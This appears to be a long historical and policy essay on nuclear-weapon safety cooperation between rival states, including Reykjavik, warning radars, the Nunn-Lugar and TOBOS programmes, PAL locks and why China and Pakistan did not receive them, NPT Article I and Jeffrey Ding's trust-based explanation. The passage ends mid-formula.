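According to the Office of the Historian's record of the Reykjavik summit on the afternoon of 11 October 1986, Reagan offered to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev feared that the United States might strike first and use its defences to stop whatever Soviet missiles survived, but Reagan said it had neither the ability nor the wish to do this. The next morning, according to the State Department's memorandum of the conversation, he added that America would share its research out of self-interest, because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one.

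Reagan was wrong about that as long as the missiles remained. Suppose each side has 5,000 warheads and a defence that can shoot down 1,000. In a full attack, 4,000 warheads still land. But if one side strikes first and destroys 90% of the other's warheads on the ground, only 500 are left to retaliate, and the defence can stop them all. If both sides have this defence, both have a reason to strike first. Reagan proposed to solve this by abolishing ballistic missiles, leaving bombers and cruise missiles, which he considered too slow for a surprise attack. That might have worked once the missiles were gone, but until then both countries would still have had a reason to strike first.

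Gorbachev had a simpler objection. According to the National Security Archive's (2006) summary, he dismissed the offer as ridiculous when the United States would not even share "milking machines". American export controls did keep much ordinary machinery from the Soviet Union, and events the following year supported his point. In 1987 it emerged that the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had sold the Soviets machine tools and controls that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The sale made Soviet submarines harder to find, so it was a form of survivability assistance, though neither company intended it as such. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Congress later imposed sanctions.

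The timing was also bad for Moscow. The Soviets would have given up their missiles over ten years and received the defences only at the end, long after Reagan had left office. Two presidential elections fell before 1996. If Soviet leaders had given each winner an 80% chance of honouring the promise, the chance of both doing so would have been 64%. Even a willing president could not have kept the promise in 1996, because the United States had no working shield to share. The Clinton administration had closed SDI in 1993. A promise of future transfer can therefore fail because later leaders don't honour it, as a restraint pledge can, and also because the donor may never have what it promised.

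The sharing treaty also disappeared from the negotiations. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986) gives the last American text. Both countries would stay in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for ten years while continuing the research, development and testing that the treaty permitted. After that, either side could deploy defences without having to share them. Gorbachev wanted to confine research and testing to laboratories, and the summit ended without agreement.

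The National Security Archive wonders what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted the offer to share SDI. Washington would then have been under pressure to deliver, despite fierce opposition from its own military. But Gorbachev would have had to allow tests outside the laboratory in return. His scientists had told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat such defences cheaply, so he probably had less to fear from SDI than he thought, and less to gain from a share in it. His adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American negotiators that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust", which is also the problem with promises of restraint.

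### Half blind

The end of the Soviet Union made another kind of help, with missile warning, more urgent. Soviet warning radars stood around the edge of the country, so in 1991 many of them were suddenly in other states, including Latvia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. Latvia wanted the Russians out, and the last radar there stopped work in 1998, leaving a gap in coverage to the north-west for several years. Full coverage of the American missile fields also required about nine satellites in long, looping orbits, but by the end of the 1990s only a few still worked, and for hours each day none of them had the fields in view. Even the full set had not covered the oceans, where American submarines would launch their missiles.

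An American who wanted to keep a counterforce option might have welcomed this. But Russia still kept missiles ready to fire on warning, and what a commander most needs from a second sensor is a reason to ignore the first. Let *a* be the chance that an attack begins in a given hour, and *f* the chance that a radar raises a false alarm in that hour. If the radar never misses a real attack, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

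*a* / (*a* + *f*(1 − *a*))

Suppose that in a bad crisis *a* is 1 in 10,000 and *f* is 1 in 1,000. An alarm then has about a 9% chance of being real. If satellites with the same error rate, which fail for unrelated reasons, also detect an attack, the chance rises to about 99%. If the satellites detect nothing, the commander can stand down. A country without satellites has to decide based on the first alarm alone, with its 9% chance of being real, and may have only ten or fifteen minutes if the missile was fired from a nearby submarine.

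On 25 January 1995 a large research rocket took off from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it resembled a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one that would explode high up and blind the radars before a bigger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Some specialists doubt that anyone in Moscow seriously considered retaliating. Relations with Washington were good enough that an attack made no sense, but the same alarm would have been harder to dismiss during a crisis.

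Norway had told Moscow about the rocket launch weeks in advance, but nobody had passed the message on to the radar crews. Better radars would not have prevented the false alarm, because the radar had correctly detected a real rocket.

### The centre that never opened

Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to exchange warning data. Officers from both countries tried this at New Year 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date. A small group of Russians joined Americans at an air force base in Colorado Springs to watch American launch reports. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent joint data exchange centre in Moscow. It would have covered the two countries' missile and space rocket launches, and many launches by other countries.

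The joint warning centre planned for Moscow never opened. The United States and Russia could not agree on who would be liable for accidents or whether Russia would tax American equipment. After the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, neither government had much interest in resolving these questions.

A working centre could have explained a harmless rocket launch within minutes, and that alone would have justified its modest cost. But it would have done little to ease Russia's fear of the United States. Each side would have supplied processed reports rather than live sensor data, and could have delayed or withheld any of them. A Russian officer could not have taken silence from the American desk as proof that no attack was coming, because a government planning an attack would also have kept silent.

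The Russian-American Observation Satellites project, RAMOS, was more ambitious. Engineers from the two countries began work in 1992 on a pair of satellites that would view the same scene from different angles. RAMOS was a research project and would not have replaced Russia's warning satellites, but the engineers would have learned to build sensors together. The Pentagon tried to drop it in 1999, but Congress objected. By 2004 costs had risen and the governments still had not agreed on terms, and the Missile Defense Agency cancelled the project that year before any satellite had flown.

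A third approach was to help Russia improve its own warning systems. In 1999 the Clinton administration offered to help finish a radar at Mishelevka, near Irkutsk in Siberia, if Russia accepted changes to the ABM Treaty that would let the United States build a missile defence in Alaska. Moscow refused. The deal would have helped Russia detect an attack but weakened its ability to retaliate. Outside analysts proposed paying for Russian satellites or supplying their sensors without that condition. Russia would then not have had to depend on shared data, although its engineers would have had to check that an American sensor contained no backdoor.

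The Russian analyst Pavel Podvig argued in the 2000s that repairing the warning system could do harm. Commanders who distrusted their sensors had good reason not to fire on warning, and better data might encourage them to return to that practice. He was probably right about periods when nobody expected an attack. But in a crisis, a president with vulnerable missiles would still have to decide whether to fire on warning, and without the repairs would have worse information. Podvig's argument therefore better supports making the missiles survivable first.

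Russia eventually did the repairs alone. It built a new generation of radars from the mid-2000s and launched the first of its new warning satellites in November 2015, almost a year after the last of the old ones had failed. By 2019 it could offer China help with a warning system.

### Outside the weapon

Help with warheads started smaller but got much further. In late 1991 Congress approved the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help the collapsing Soviet Union transport, store and dismantle its nuclear weapons safely. In *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker 2023), people who did the technical work recall Viktor Mikhailov, soon to be Russia's atomic energy minister, arriving in Washington that November with requests for emergency equipment and plutonium containers. The United States then supplied armoured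 blankets, safer railway cars, tools for accident teams, and containers that could withstand fire and impact.

None of this went inside a weapon. American engineers designing a container had to know the size and heat output of its contents, which was already sensitive information, but they didn't need to know how the warhead worked. Russian officials could inspect a railway car and confirm that it had no hidden function.

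Russia Matters (2017) calls the risks that both presidents took "almost implausible", since America was paying institutions that had targeted it and Russia was letting its former enemy into them. In December 1992, on the sidelines of a meeting at Los Alamos, Russian specialists asked to talk about the safety of taking warheads apart. Washington did not respond for months, so the American laboratories went ahead with unclassified seminars. By the end of September 1993, Sandia was running 40 small projects with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in all. Its vice president, Roger Hagengruber, recalled three rules: treat the Russians with respect, bargain hard, and always keep your word.

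### A cable at Semipalatinsk

In the same Reykjavik session where he offered to share missile defences, Reagan asked the Soviets to accept CORRTEX, a way of measuring underground nuclear tests, so that he could seek ratification of two old treaties limiting the size of such tests. CORRTEX uses a cable buried near the explosion. The shock wave crushes the cable from one end, and the speed of the crushing shows how powerful the explosion was.

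The two countries tried it in the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, with one test in Nevada and another at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. Each side's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site, only metres from some of its best-kept secrets. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific leader of the weapons institute at Snezhinsk, told Hecker that the Soviet team worried that the cable might also pick up electrical signals from the exploding device. The team could hardly explain this without revealing what such signals might give away. The measurement didn't need the high-frequency part of the signal, so the scientists filtered it out.

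Avrorin thought trust was the experiment's most important result and that it shaped everything he later did with the Americans. He had learned that he could tell them which information was secret without revealing it, and that they would help him protect it. Paul White of Los Alamos, who led much of the later work, had also met his Russian counterparts during the talks on the experiment. The engineers who monitored warheads in the 1990s needed years of meetings, whereas one speech in Ann Arbor had been enough to share the idea of a coded switch. This fits Ding's argument about complex technology. The experiment wasn't enough on its own. Rodion Voznyuk, also of Snezhinsk, expected its importance to fade, and it might have if the Soviet Union had not collapsed.

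### TOBOS

The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, signed in December 1994, gave the laboratories' contacts a legal basis. It let specialists discuss accidents, fires, theft and dismantlement, but limited what each side could disclose. At a workshop in the closed city of Sarov in June 2000, Americans explained how a common solvent could loosen explosive that had stuck to other warhead parts. A Russian specialist said the Americans had "given us a gift".

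TOBOS, from the Russian for technologies for the safety of dangerous systems, was the project that came closest to the weapons themselves. It was meant to let Russia's defence ministry know at all times whether anyone had disturbed a stored warhead. Sandia National Laboratories' *International Security News* reported in March 2001 that a small control unit on each container would sound an alarm if it detected an unauthorised action. An alarm station at the site and a remote post of the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the ministry that guards nuclear weapons, would both monitor the units. The ministry wanted the system tested under its own routine procedures, covering shipping, transport and long storage.

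VNIIA, a Moscow institute that did much the same work as Sandia, developed the system with other Russian institutes and companies. Sandia had a similar system, and each laboratory tested the other's. The Americans helped with concepts, test sites and troubleshooting, and both sides avoided codes and performance data. As with negative guidance to France, the recipient designed its own system, but here engineers could also see the other side's version working. Field trials followed at a defence ministry centre near St Petersburg, with versions for storage sites, trucks and trains. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA told Hecker that the ministry later installed some of the technologies at its own facilities.

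Russia avoided several problems by building its own version of the system. Russian engineers knew every component, so they did not have to search American hardware for a backdoor. The alarms went to Russian posts and did not reveal warhead locations to the United States. When relations worsened, Washington had no spare parts to withhold. But this approach required engineers good enough to build such a system, and a recipient without them would have had to take the American version or go without.

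TOBOS made Russian warheads safer from thieves and disloyal insiders, but no harder for an American missile to destroy. That is probably one reason it was possible, because neither government had to consider whether it was giving up, or asking for, a military advantage.

### A test ban, computers and liability

The exchange did relate to the deterrent in another way, because both countries were about to sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests and would have to keep their warheads reliable without exploding any. In March 1996 Clinton signed a directive, PDD-47, that aimed in part to maintain the competence of the people responsible for confidence in both countries' stockpiles. An American had asked Russia's deputy minister, Lev Ryabev, what worried him most about maintaining Russian warheads under a ban. He answered "People," because designers who had never seen a test might not recognise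 the danger in a small change.

So the United States was helping a rival keep its nuclear weapons in working order while both gave up a technology that would have improved them. This is the closest the Russian record comes to a trade of help for restraint, though there was no formal agreement to trade one for the other. The help was small, and nothing suggests that Russia signed the test ban to get it. The American Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

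The problem Gorbachev had raised with his example of milking machines recurred on a smaller scale. Mikhailov left a meeting with the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, believing that the United States would supply fast modern computers. The State and Commerce departments prohibited the transfer, and Victor Reis, an assistant secretary at the Energy Department, could not get the decision reversed. As in 1986, the people making the offer did not control the export licences. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the cooperation in Washington, told Hecker that the matter remained a sore point for years.

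The exchange lost its focus after 2000, when the governments widened it to include monitoring the dismantlement of warheads. Funding grew and more laboratories joined. The subjects moved towards arms control, which required more sensitive information, and the Russian authorities began refusing projects. In 2003 politicians told the Russian laboratories to sign no new contracts. American negotiators then wanted new documents on liability and intellectual property, and the liability problem damaged the exchange as much as it had damaged the joint warning centre. The participants say the agreement expired in 2005 and the last work ended by 2009, while Ding dates its end to 2007. Olga Vorontsova of the Sarov institute thought the programme had exhausted its original purpose, but had shown that sensitive cooperation was possible "in the absence of political friendship".

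Wider cooperation between the United States and Russia on nuclear security lasted until 2014, when they suspended nearly all of it after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia kept what it had learned. In *Nuclear security in Russia*, Bunn and Kovchegin (2018) noted that Russian nuclear security had kept evolving since then, but that outsiders knew much less about how.

### Whose money

Critics in Congress complained from the start that American aid let Russia spend its own money on new weapons. Russia did deploy a new land-based missile, the Topol-M, in 1997, while accepting American help to guard and dismantle old ones. Congress had tried to prevent this by requiring the president to certify that recipients were forgoing military modernisation beyond their legitimate defence needs, but "legitimate" could be interpreted broadly.

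Aid frees only the money that the recipient would otherwise have spent on the same work. The Nunn-Lugar programme cost very roughly $400 million a year. If a nearly bankrupt Russia would have paid for only a tenth of the work itself, the aid freed $40 million a year, too little to buy much of a missile force. If Russia would have paid for four-fifths, the aid freed $320 million a year.

The fraction was low in the early 1990s and rose later. Under the exchange agreement, Russia was meant to share the costs, but for years it mostly could not. The average wage at Sarov was still about $160 a month at the start of 2001, according to a Russian report that Sandia National Laboratories reprinted, but state funding had just returned and managers were planning large increases. The critics' argument was therefore weak when the programme began and considerably stronger ten years later. A donor could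 respond by asking for a larger contribution as the recipient recovers, or by giving things the recipient would not have bought for itself.

Much of the money also paid for cutting up missiles, bombers and submarines, which left Russia with fewer weapons whatever it did with the savings. The payments to weapons scientists are harder to defend that way. Yuri Barmakov, who ran VNIIA, said that even modest contracts were a great help at the time, and Ryabev told Hecker that joint research had a positive effect on the Russians who looked after the warheads. American money helped keep Russia's weapons laboratories running. Washington accepted this because unpaid weapons designers might sell their knowledge elsewhere, and because a Russia that could no longer look after its warheads seemed more dangerous than one that could.

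## 1990 to 2007: why China and Pakistan did not get American weapon locks

While American specialists were helping Russia guard its warheads, Washington considered giving weapon locks, called permissive action links (PALs), to China and Pakistan. China asked for them more than once. American officials debated offering them to Pakistan in 1998, the year it tested nuclear weapons, and again after the attacks of September 2001. Neither country got them. China's weapons scientists got a few years of visits and workshops, and Pakistan got roughly $100 million worth of fences, sensors, detectors and other equipment that stayed outside the warhead.

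### A request from Lop Nur

China made an early request for PAL technology through Harold Agnew, the physicist who had pressed for locks on American weapons in Europe. In 1982, after leaving Los Alamos, he became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Hecker (2026) wrote in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Agnew's hosts let him walk through the test tunnels and asked him to take the request back to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow such help. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted.

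In June 1989 the Chinese army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square, and for several days foreign governments could not tell whether every unit would obey the leadership. If the army had split, China's control of its nuclear weapons would have depended on the loyalty of the men guarding them. That risk made locks more attractive, but the sanctions that followed the crackdown made it harder for the United States to provide them. Chinese scientists raised the subject of locks again in later years, and Washington never settled on a clear answer.

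The visits continued all the same. A party from Los Alamos toured Lop Nur and several weapons institutes in June 1990, and in February 1994 a Chinese delegation that included a general visited the three American weapons laboratories. That May, Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, sent the Department of Energy a paper on what his staff had learned. They thought the Chinese had designed their weapons mainly to be reliable and kept them safe through strict procedures. The weapons apparently were not "one-point safe", so an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at a single point might cause a significant nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that better withstand fire and impact.

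A PAL would not have solved either problem, because a coded lock cannot stop a burning truck from setting off the explosive. China therefore needed more than PALs, and they were perhaps not its most urgent need.

### What each side might learn

Some Americans feared that if China learned how PALs worked, it would also learn how to defeat the ones on American weapons. According to a New York Times report quoted in *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007), the Clinton administration withheld the locks out of a broader fear that sharing them might reveal too much about American weaponry in general.

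The fear of revealing how American warheads work was more reasonable than the fear of exposing weaknesses in American locks. To exploit such a weakness, China would first have had to get hold of an American weapon, and a good code stays secure even if an enemy knows everything else about the lock. But the later PALs were tied closely to the firing system, so explaining the lock would also have revealed something about how the warhead fires, which a Chinese designer could have used without stealing a weapon.

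Chinese officials feared, with reason, that the Americans were coming to gather intelligence. According to Hecker, only two of the five visitors in 1990 were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three were associated with foreign intelligence analysis, and the Chinese knew it. In 1982 Agnew had taken rock samples home from Lop Nur, with his hosts' permission, and given them to Los Alamos to analyse. The type of rock affects how strongly an underground explosion shakes distant instruments, so the samples could have helped Americans estimate the size of Chinese tests.

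Access was also unequal. The Chinese asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the 1990 visit, and the Department of Energy refused. China kept secrets too. In October 1994 it tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur the same week that Hecker and four colleagues were guests of its weapons academy in Mianyang, and Hecker did not know about the test at the time. Work on a PAL would have needed much more openness, because an engineer fitting a lock has to know how the warhead arms itself.

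### "Legal" and "mutually beneficial"

The State Department authorised regular contacts between the laboratories in July 1994, but limited them at first to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six government bodies supervised the programme. Hecker had wanted it to include weapon safety, and hoped that success with the permitted subjects would eventually build enough trust for the sensitive ones. Workshops began in 1996, and in June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. The work was useful but a small part of what the Chinese weapons academy did. Its former head, Hu Side, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on such subjects.

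The programme then ran into an American spying scandal. A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox concluded in January 1999 that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads. In March, press reports named Los Alamos as a suspected source, and the laboratory fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

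A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence and agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also wanted a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, because those contacts might be valuable for safety and for command and control. According to Hecker, the government ignored this advice. China broke off contact with the American laboratories.

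When he tried to restart the exchange in 2004, Hu told him the Chinese wanted a letter from a senior American official stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The Chinese would not drop the condition, partly because the Cox report had convinced many people in China that the country's celebrated weapons pioneers owed their success to stolen secrets, and the scientists wanted to restore their reputations.

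China began working with Russia's weapons institutes in 1992 and was still doing so in 2020. In 1994 Los Alamos thought that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, but nobody has confirmed this, and Russian sources describe mostly weapons science. Hecker regretted losing contacts that had given America one of its few ways of learning about the Chinese programme. He had built them himself, but the Jeremiah panel, which had no such stake, also saw a use for them. Outsiders still can't tell how good China's locks are. In July 2026, according to NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear risks, rivalry had derailed official contact on nuclear security, and experts were continuing the discussions unofficially.

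### Help as far as the fence

Lewis quotes officials who said that the American government debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, first right after Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998 and again in 2001. Weapons scientists favoured sharing, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that it would be illegal under both the NPT and American law.

In October 1999, between these debates, General Pervez Musharraf seized power in a coup. Lewis recalls that a friend of his responded with an article urging Washington to declassify basic information about PALs. The proposal was clever because information published for everyone is harder to call assistance to Pakistan, and Pakistani engineers could have used it to build locks without American involvement. Declassification would have repeated what John McNaughton did for the Soviet Union in a 1962 speech, though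 the basic idea was no longer new by 1999.

The attacks of September 2001 made the security of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal urgent. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden that August, and the United States now needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The Bush administration began a highly classified programme that spent almost $100 million over six years. Fox News' *U.S. Is Secretly Helping Pakistan Guard Nuclear Arms* lists helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment, and training for Pakistanis in the United States. Foreign Policy In Focus' *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security* adds intrusion detectors and identification systems. That was about $17 million a year, roughly 4% of what the United States was spending on the Nunn-Lugar programme in the former Soviet Union, although Pakistan's arsenal was far smaller.

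Most of this equipment works best against outsiders. The meeting with bin Laden had raised concern about people already working inside the programme, who were probably the most important threat, and Pakistan got the least help against them. Identification systems and training offer some protection, but if an officer is already standing next to a complete weapon, a lock inside it may be the last obstacle.

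The Americans also had trouble finding out what their money achieved. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) summarises a debate in Washington over whether Pakistan's reluctance to reveal critical details of its arsenal had made the programme less effective. Pakistan had a good military reason to withhold those details, since its weapons survive partly because India doesn't know where they are. A donor that followed its sensors to the depots would learn their locations.

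Secrecy also protected both governments from embarrassment at home. The New York Times held its report on the programme for three years at the administration's request, as CJR's *The Times‘s Three-Year Silence on Pakistan’s Nukes* (2007) pointed out. When the report appeared in November 2007, Pakistan's Foreign Office called it distorted and exaggerated. Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) quotes a spokesperson saying that Pakistan was only learning from other countries' best practices and that its "red lines" had always been clear.

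### A switch that nobody could inspect

According to the report that Lewis quotes, the Pakistanis suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the Americans turn the weapons off. A PAL is already a device for turning a weapon off, so adding a backdoor, a hidden circuit that blocked the weapon on a secret signal, would be a small change.

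Checking the locks would have been very hard, because the tamper barriers that keep thieves out of the advanced American PALs also hinder an honest buyer who wants to see what is inside. The United States could have given the Pakistanis full drawings and spare units to take apart, but that would have revealed exactly the information it wanted to protect.

Pakistan had reason to be suspicious. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that the Pentagon had drawn up plans to remove Pakistan's weapons if the government lost control of them. A kill switch in the locks would be extremely useful in such an operation. Even if no American ever intended to install one, Pakistan could not rely on that, because the United States had both the opportunity and a motive.

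The two sides also wanted different things from cooperation on locks. The Americans wanted details of the Pakistani weapon designs, because fitting a lock properly requires knowing how much space there is, what current the firing circuit carries, and where a break in the circuit cannot simply be wired around. The Pakistanis wanted only the concept, which they would apply themselves. Handing over their designs would have shown the United States how to disable their weapons even without a kill switch.

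Negative guidance, which Kissinger had offered France, would not have solved this problem, because the recipient has to show its designs to the adviser. France could tolerate that because it did not expect the United States to attack it or seize its weapons. Pakistan did worry about seizure, so it could safely use only general ideas and equipment that it could take apart. Pakistani officials later said they had fitted coded locks of their own, but no outsider has been able to examine the locks.

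Modest exchanges of ideas have continued. NTI has taken part in workshops with India, Pakistan, France and Britain on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a country examines its own protections against mistaken or unauthorised use. These reviews do not require a country to install anything or show its designs to foreigners.

### What Article I forbids

Article I of the NPT imposes two duties on the United States. The first is not to transfer nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them to any recipient, including the other nuclear-weapon states, but a lock is none of these. The second is "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" any state that the treaty does not count as a nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or control over such weapons.

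Under the treaty, any state that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 is a nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it has joined. China first tested in 1964, so it had this status in 1982, even though it did not join until 1992. The Department of Energy's answer to Agnew was therefore wrong, or at least needed a better argument than one based on the treaty. The United States was already discussing the principles of PALs with France in the early 1970s, when France was also outside the treaty.

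Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Pakistan is a non-nuclear-weapon state even though it has nuclear weapons, because it first tested one in 1998, more than thirty years after the treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967. Pakistan has never joined the treaty and so has no duties under it, but the treaty's ban on assistance still binds the United States. The dispute was about whether giving Pakistan a lock would count as prohibited assistance.

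The argument for sharing locks rests on the treaty's words "manufacture" and "acquire". Pakistan had already manufactured its weapons, and a lock that prevents unauthorized use does not help anyone manufacture or acquire one. This is a natural reading, and it fits the treaty's purpose, since the theft of a Pakistani bomb would be an especially dangerous form of proliferation.

But Pakistan was still manufacturing warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it now has about 170, and note that American intelligence in 1999 expected it to have 60 to 80 by 2020. Pakistan must have built most of its present stockpile after the debate over locks began. If its engineers had designed an American PAL into each new warhead, the United States would have been supplying a component for weapons that did not exist yet. This objection is strong against a built-in lock, weaker against one that fits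 onto an existing weapon, and weakest against general advice. The word "encourage" raises a further difficulty, because other governments might have concluded that a country that builds a bomb will eventually get help with it.

The treaty's use of the word "control" is also a problem. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) examined whether Articles I and II allow a nuclear-weapon state to station weapons with its allies. Hood found that "control" can mean either a restraining influence or real power over something, and that neither the negotiating record nor later practice settles which is meant. She was not writing about locks, but on a very literal reading, a PAL would help Pakistan's government acquire control over Pakistan's weapons, which Article I forbids. That would be perverse, because the drafters were trying to stop weapons from passing to new owners.

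American practice does not fit the strict reading either. If "in any way" covers a lock, it should arguably also cover the sensors and detectors around the depot, which help Pakistan keep its arsenal too, yet the administration supplied those. It seems to have refused help only with the warhead itself, a distinction that Article I does not make. The Atomic Energy Act comes closer to making it, because it restricts information about weapon design but not about fences. Domestic law therefore explains what happened better than the treaty does. It is also easier to change, since Congress can amend a statute without the consent of some 190 other governments.

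### Locks and assembled weapons

Even if the law had allowed the United States to share the locks, it would have had a defensible reason to refuse. The political scientist Peter Feaver warned that locks can encourage a new nuclear state to deploy its weapons more riskily. Governments want nuclear weapons that always work when they order an attack and never work otherwise, and these aims conflict. A government that stores its weapons in pieces for fear of unauthorised use may assemble them once it has a reliable lock.

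Kristensen and colleagues cite a former head of Pakistan's missile organisation, who said in 2013 that the country stored each warhead in three or four parts at three or four locations and assembled it only at the last moment. If a weapon is split between three sites, and thieves have an independent 5% chance of success at each, they get all three parts with a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000. A whole weapon kept at one such site behind a coded lock would be equally safe only if the lock defeated 399 out of every 400 thieves who reached it.

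A good PAL might do that well, but Pakistan would have had to believe the claim without being able to test it. The comparison is also less favourable to separate storage than it looks, because the risks are not really independent. A senior officer who can order the parts brought together faces one obstacle, not three. A lock protects well against him if somebody else holds the code.

Assembled weapons that can disperse are also harder to destroy, so the benefit and the danger of locks come from the same change in deployment. A donor that provides locks to protect a deterrent has to accept some of the risk Feaver described.

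Pakistan's nuclear posture became more dangerous even though it did not get American PALs. Because it feared a quick Indian invasion, Pakistan developed the Nasr, a short-range missile for use against advancing Indian armour. The missile is of little use if its warhead is in pieces at several depots when the tanks arrive, so Pakistan has a strong incentive to assemble warheads early. According to Kristensen and colleagues, weapons of this kind are the main reason American confidence in Pakistan's nuclear security turned into concern.

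Feaver's warning also does little to explain the American decision. The press report that Lewis quotes on the debate mentions legal concerns, Pakistani suspicion and the fear of revealing too much about American weapons, but not the danger of riskier deployment. The Pentagon heard the same objection about the Soviet Union in 1963 and shared the idea of locks anyway.

### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding offered a different explanation in 2024. If a safety device is simple, the donor only has to convey the idea and the recipient can build its own version, but a complex device depends on tacit knowledge, which engineers learn by working alongside others and cannot fully write down. Passing on that knowledge requires long contact between specialists, during which each side risks exposing secrets about its own weapons. The transfer of a complex device therefore succeeds only where the two sides'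 specialists already trust each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers on AI use nuclear history, takes complexity and trust as the key factors in Ding's argument and applies them to proposals for similar locks on AI systems.

He tested the explanation on four cases, all with the United States as the donor.

| Recipient | What was at issue | Earlier technical ties | Result |
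|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea of a simple coded switch | Few | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Modern PALs | Occasional visits, later under close supervision | Not shared |
| Russia, 1994 to 2007 | Systems for guarding and monitoring warheads | Joint measurement of nuclear tests, then years of laboratory contacts | Shared |
| Pakistan, after 1998 | Modern PALs | Almost none | Not shared |

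The pattern fits, especially in the dispute with Pakistan over designs and concepts. Pakistan asked for the part of the technology that can be shared without trust, but the Americans could not make a modern lock work with that part alone.

The law explains less, because although it separates Pakistan from the others, China had the same status as Russia under the NPT. The Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle to helping both countries, but the United States and Russia negotiated an agreement that dealt with the problem. The United States could have tried to do the same with China.

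Domestic politics is a more serious rival to Ding's explanation, which is a lack of trust. The Cox report ended the Chinese exchange, not distrust between engineers. The report cannot explain why China had no locks by then, because the first refusal came seventeen years earlier, but politics had also limited the contacts before 1999. Hecker describes Chinese colleagues who were candid and eager to work with Los Alamos, and an American bureaucracy that would not let the relationship develop as the Russian one had. If he is right, political decisions were partly responsible for the missing trust, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. But Hecker, like Ding, thought that work on weapon safety had to wait until easier projects had built more trust.

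Comparing Russia with China and Pakistan is also a problem, because Russia did not get modern American PALs either. The best-known American help to Russia was containers, railway cars and alarm systems, and Pakistan got sensors and detectors, all of which are outside the warhead. A cruder rule accounts for the four cases about as well as Ding's: Washington would share the idea of a lock, and equipment for use around a rival's weapons, but not a modern lock to go inside them. Under this rule Russia and Pakistan look more alike than the table suggests, although American cooperation with Russia went much deeper.

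Four cases cannot decide between these explanations. If ten explanations were unrelated to the truth and each had an even chance of matching any one case, each would have a 1/16 chance of matching all four, and the chance that at least one did would be 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%. Ding's account deserves more credit than a lucky guess because he also describes the steps that led to each outcome, and those steps can be checked against what the participants remember. It would face a harder test if a government that was legally free to share offered a complex lock to a rival whose engineers it hardly knew.

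## 2001 to 2026: accepting China's build-up, and Russian help with its warning system

A state that wants its rival's deterrent to survive can, without supplying anything, stop objecting while the rival builds a stronger force with its own money. This avoids most of the problems that kept American locks out of Chinese and Pakistani warheads, because neither state has to show the other a design and the rival has no foreign parts to check for a kill switch. McNamara took this attitude to Soviet silos in 1962. In September 2001 the George W. Bush administration seemed about to take the same attitude to China's build-up, but then denied it over several days.

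### "You may proceed"

China had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. *China's Nuclear Agenda* (Gill and Mulvenon, 2001) described this force as a real but fragile deterrent, barely able to retaliate after an attack. Bush wanted a missile defence against what his officials called rogue states, such as North Korea. China feared that even a small defence could stop the few missiles it would have left after an American first strike.

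On 2 September the New York Times reported how the administration hoped to deal with this objection. David Sanger's story is reproduced in a mailing-list post by AuYeung (2001), *Bush OKs China Buildup, Proposes Lifting Test Ban Curb*. Senior officials told Sanger that they would tell Beijing they did not object to its build-up. They reasoned that China was going to modernise anyway, so the United States might as well gain something by accepting it. If China could overwhelm the shield, it might stop complaining about it. One official added that the two countries might someday discuss resuming nuclear tests.

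The reasoning about the shield is sound as far as it goes. Let *N* be the number of Chinese missiles, *s* the share that survives a first strike, and *d* the number that the defence can stop. The number that reach the United States in retaliation is
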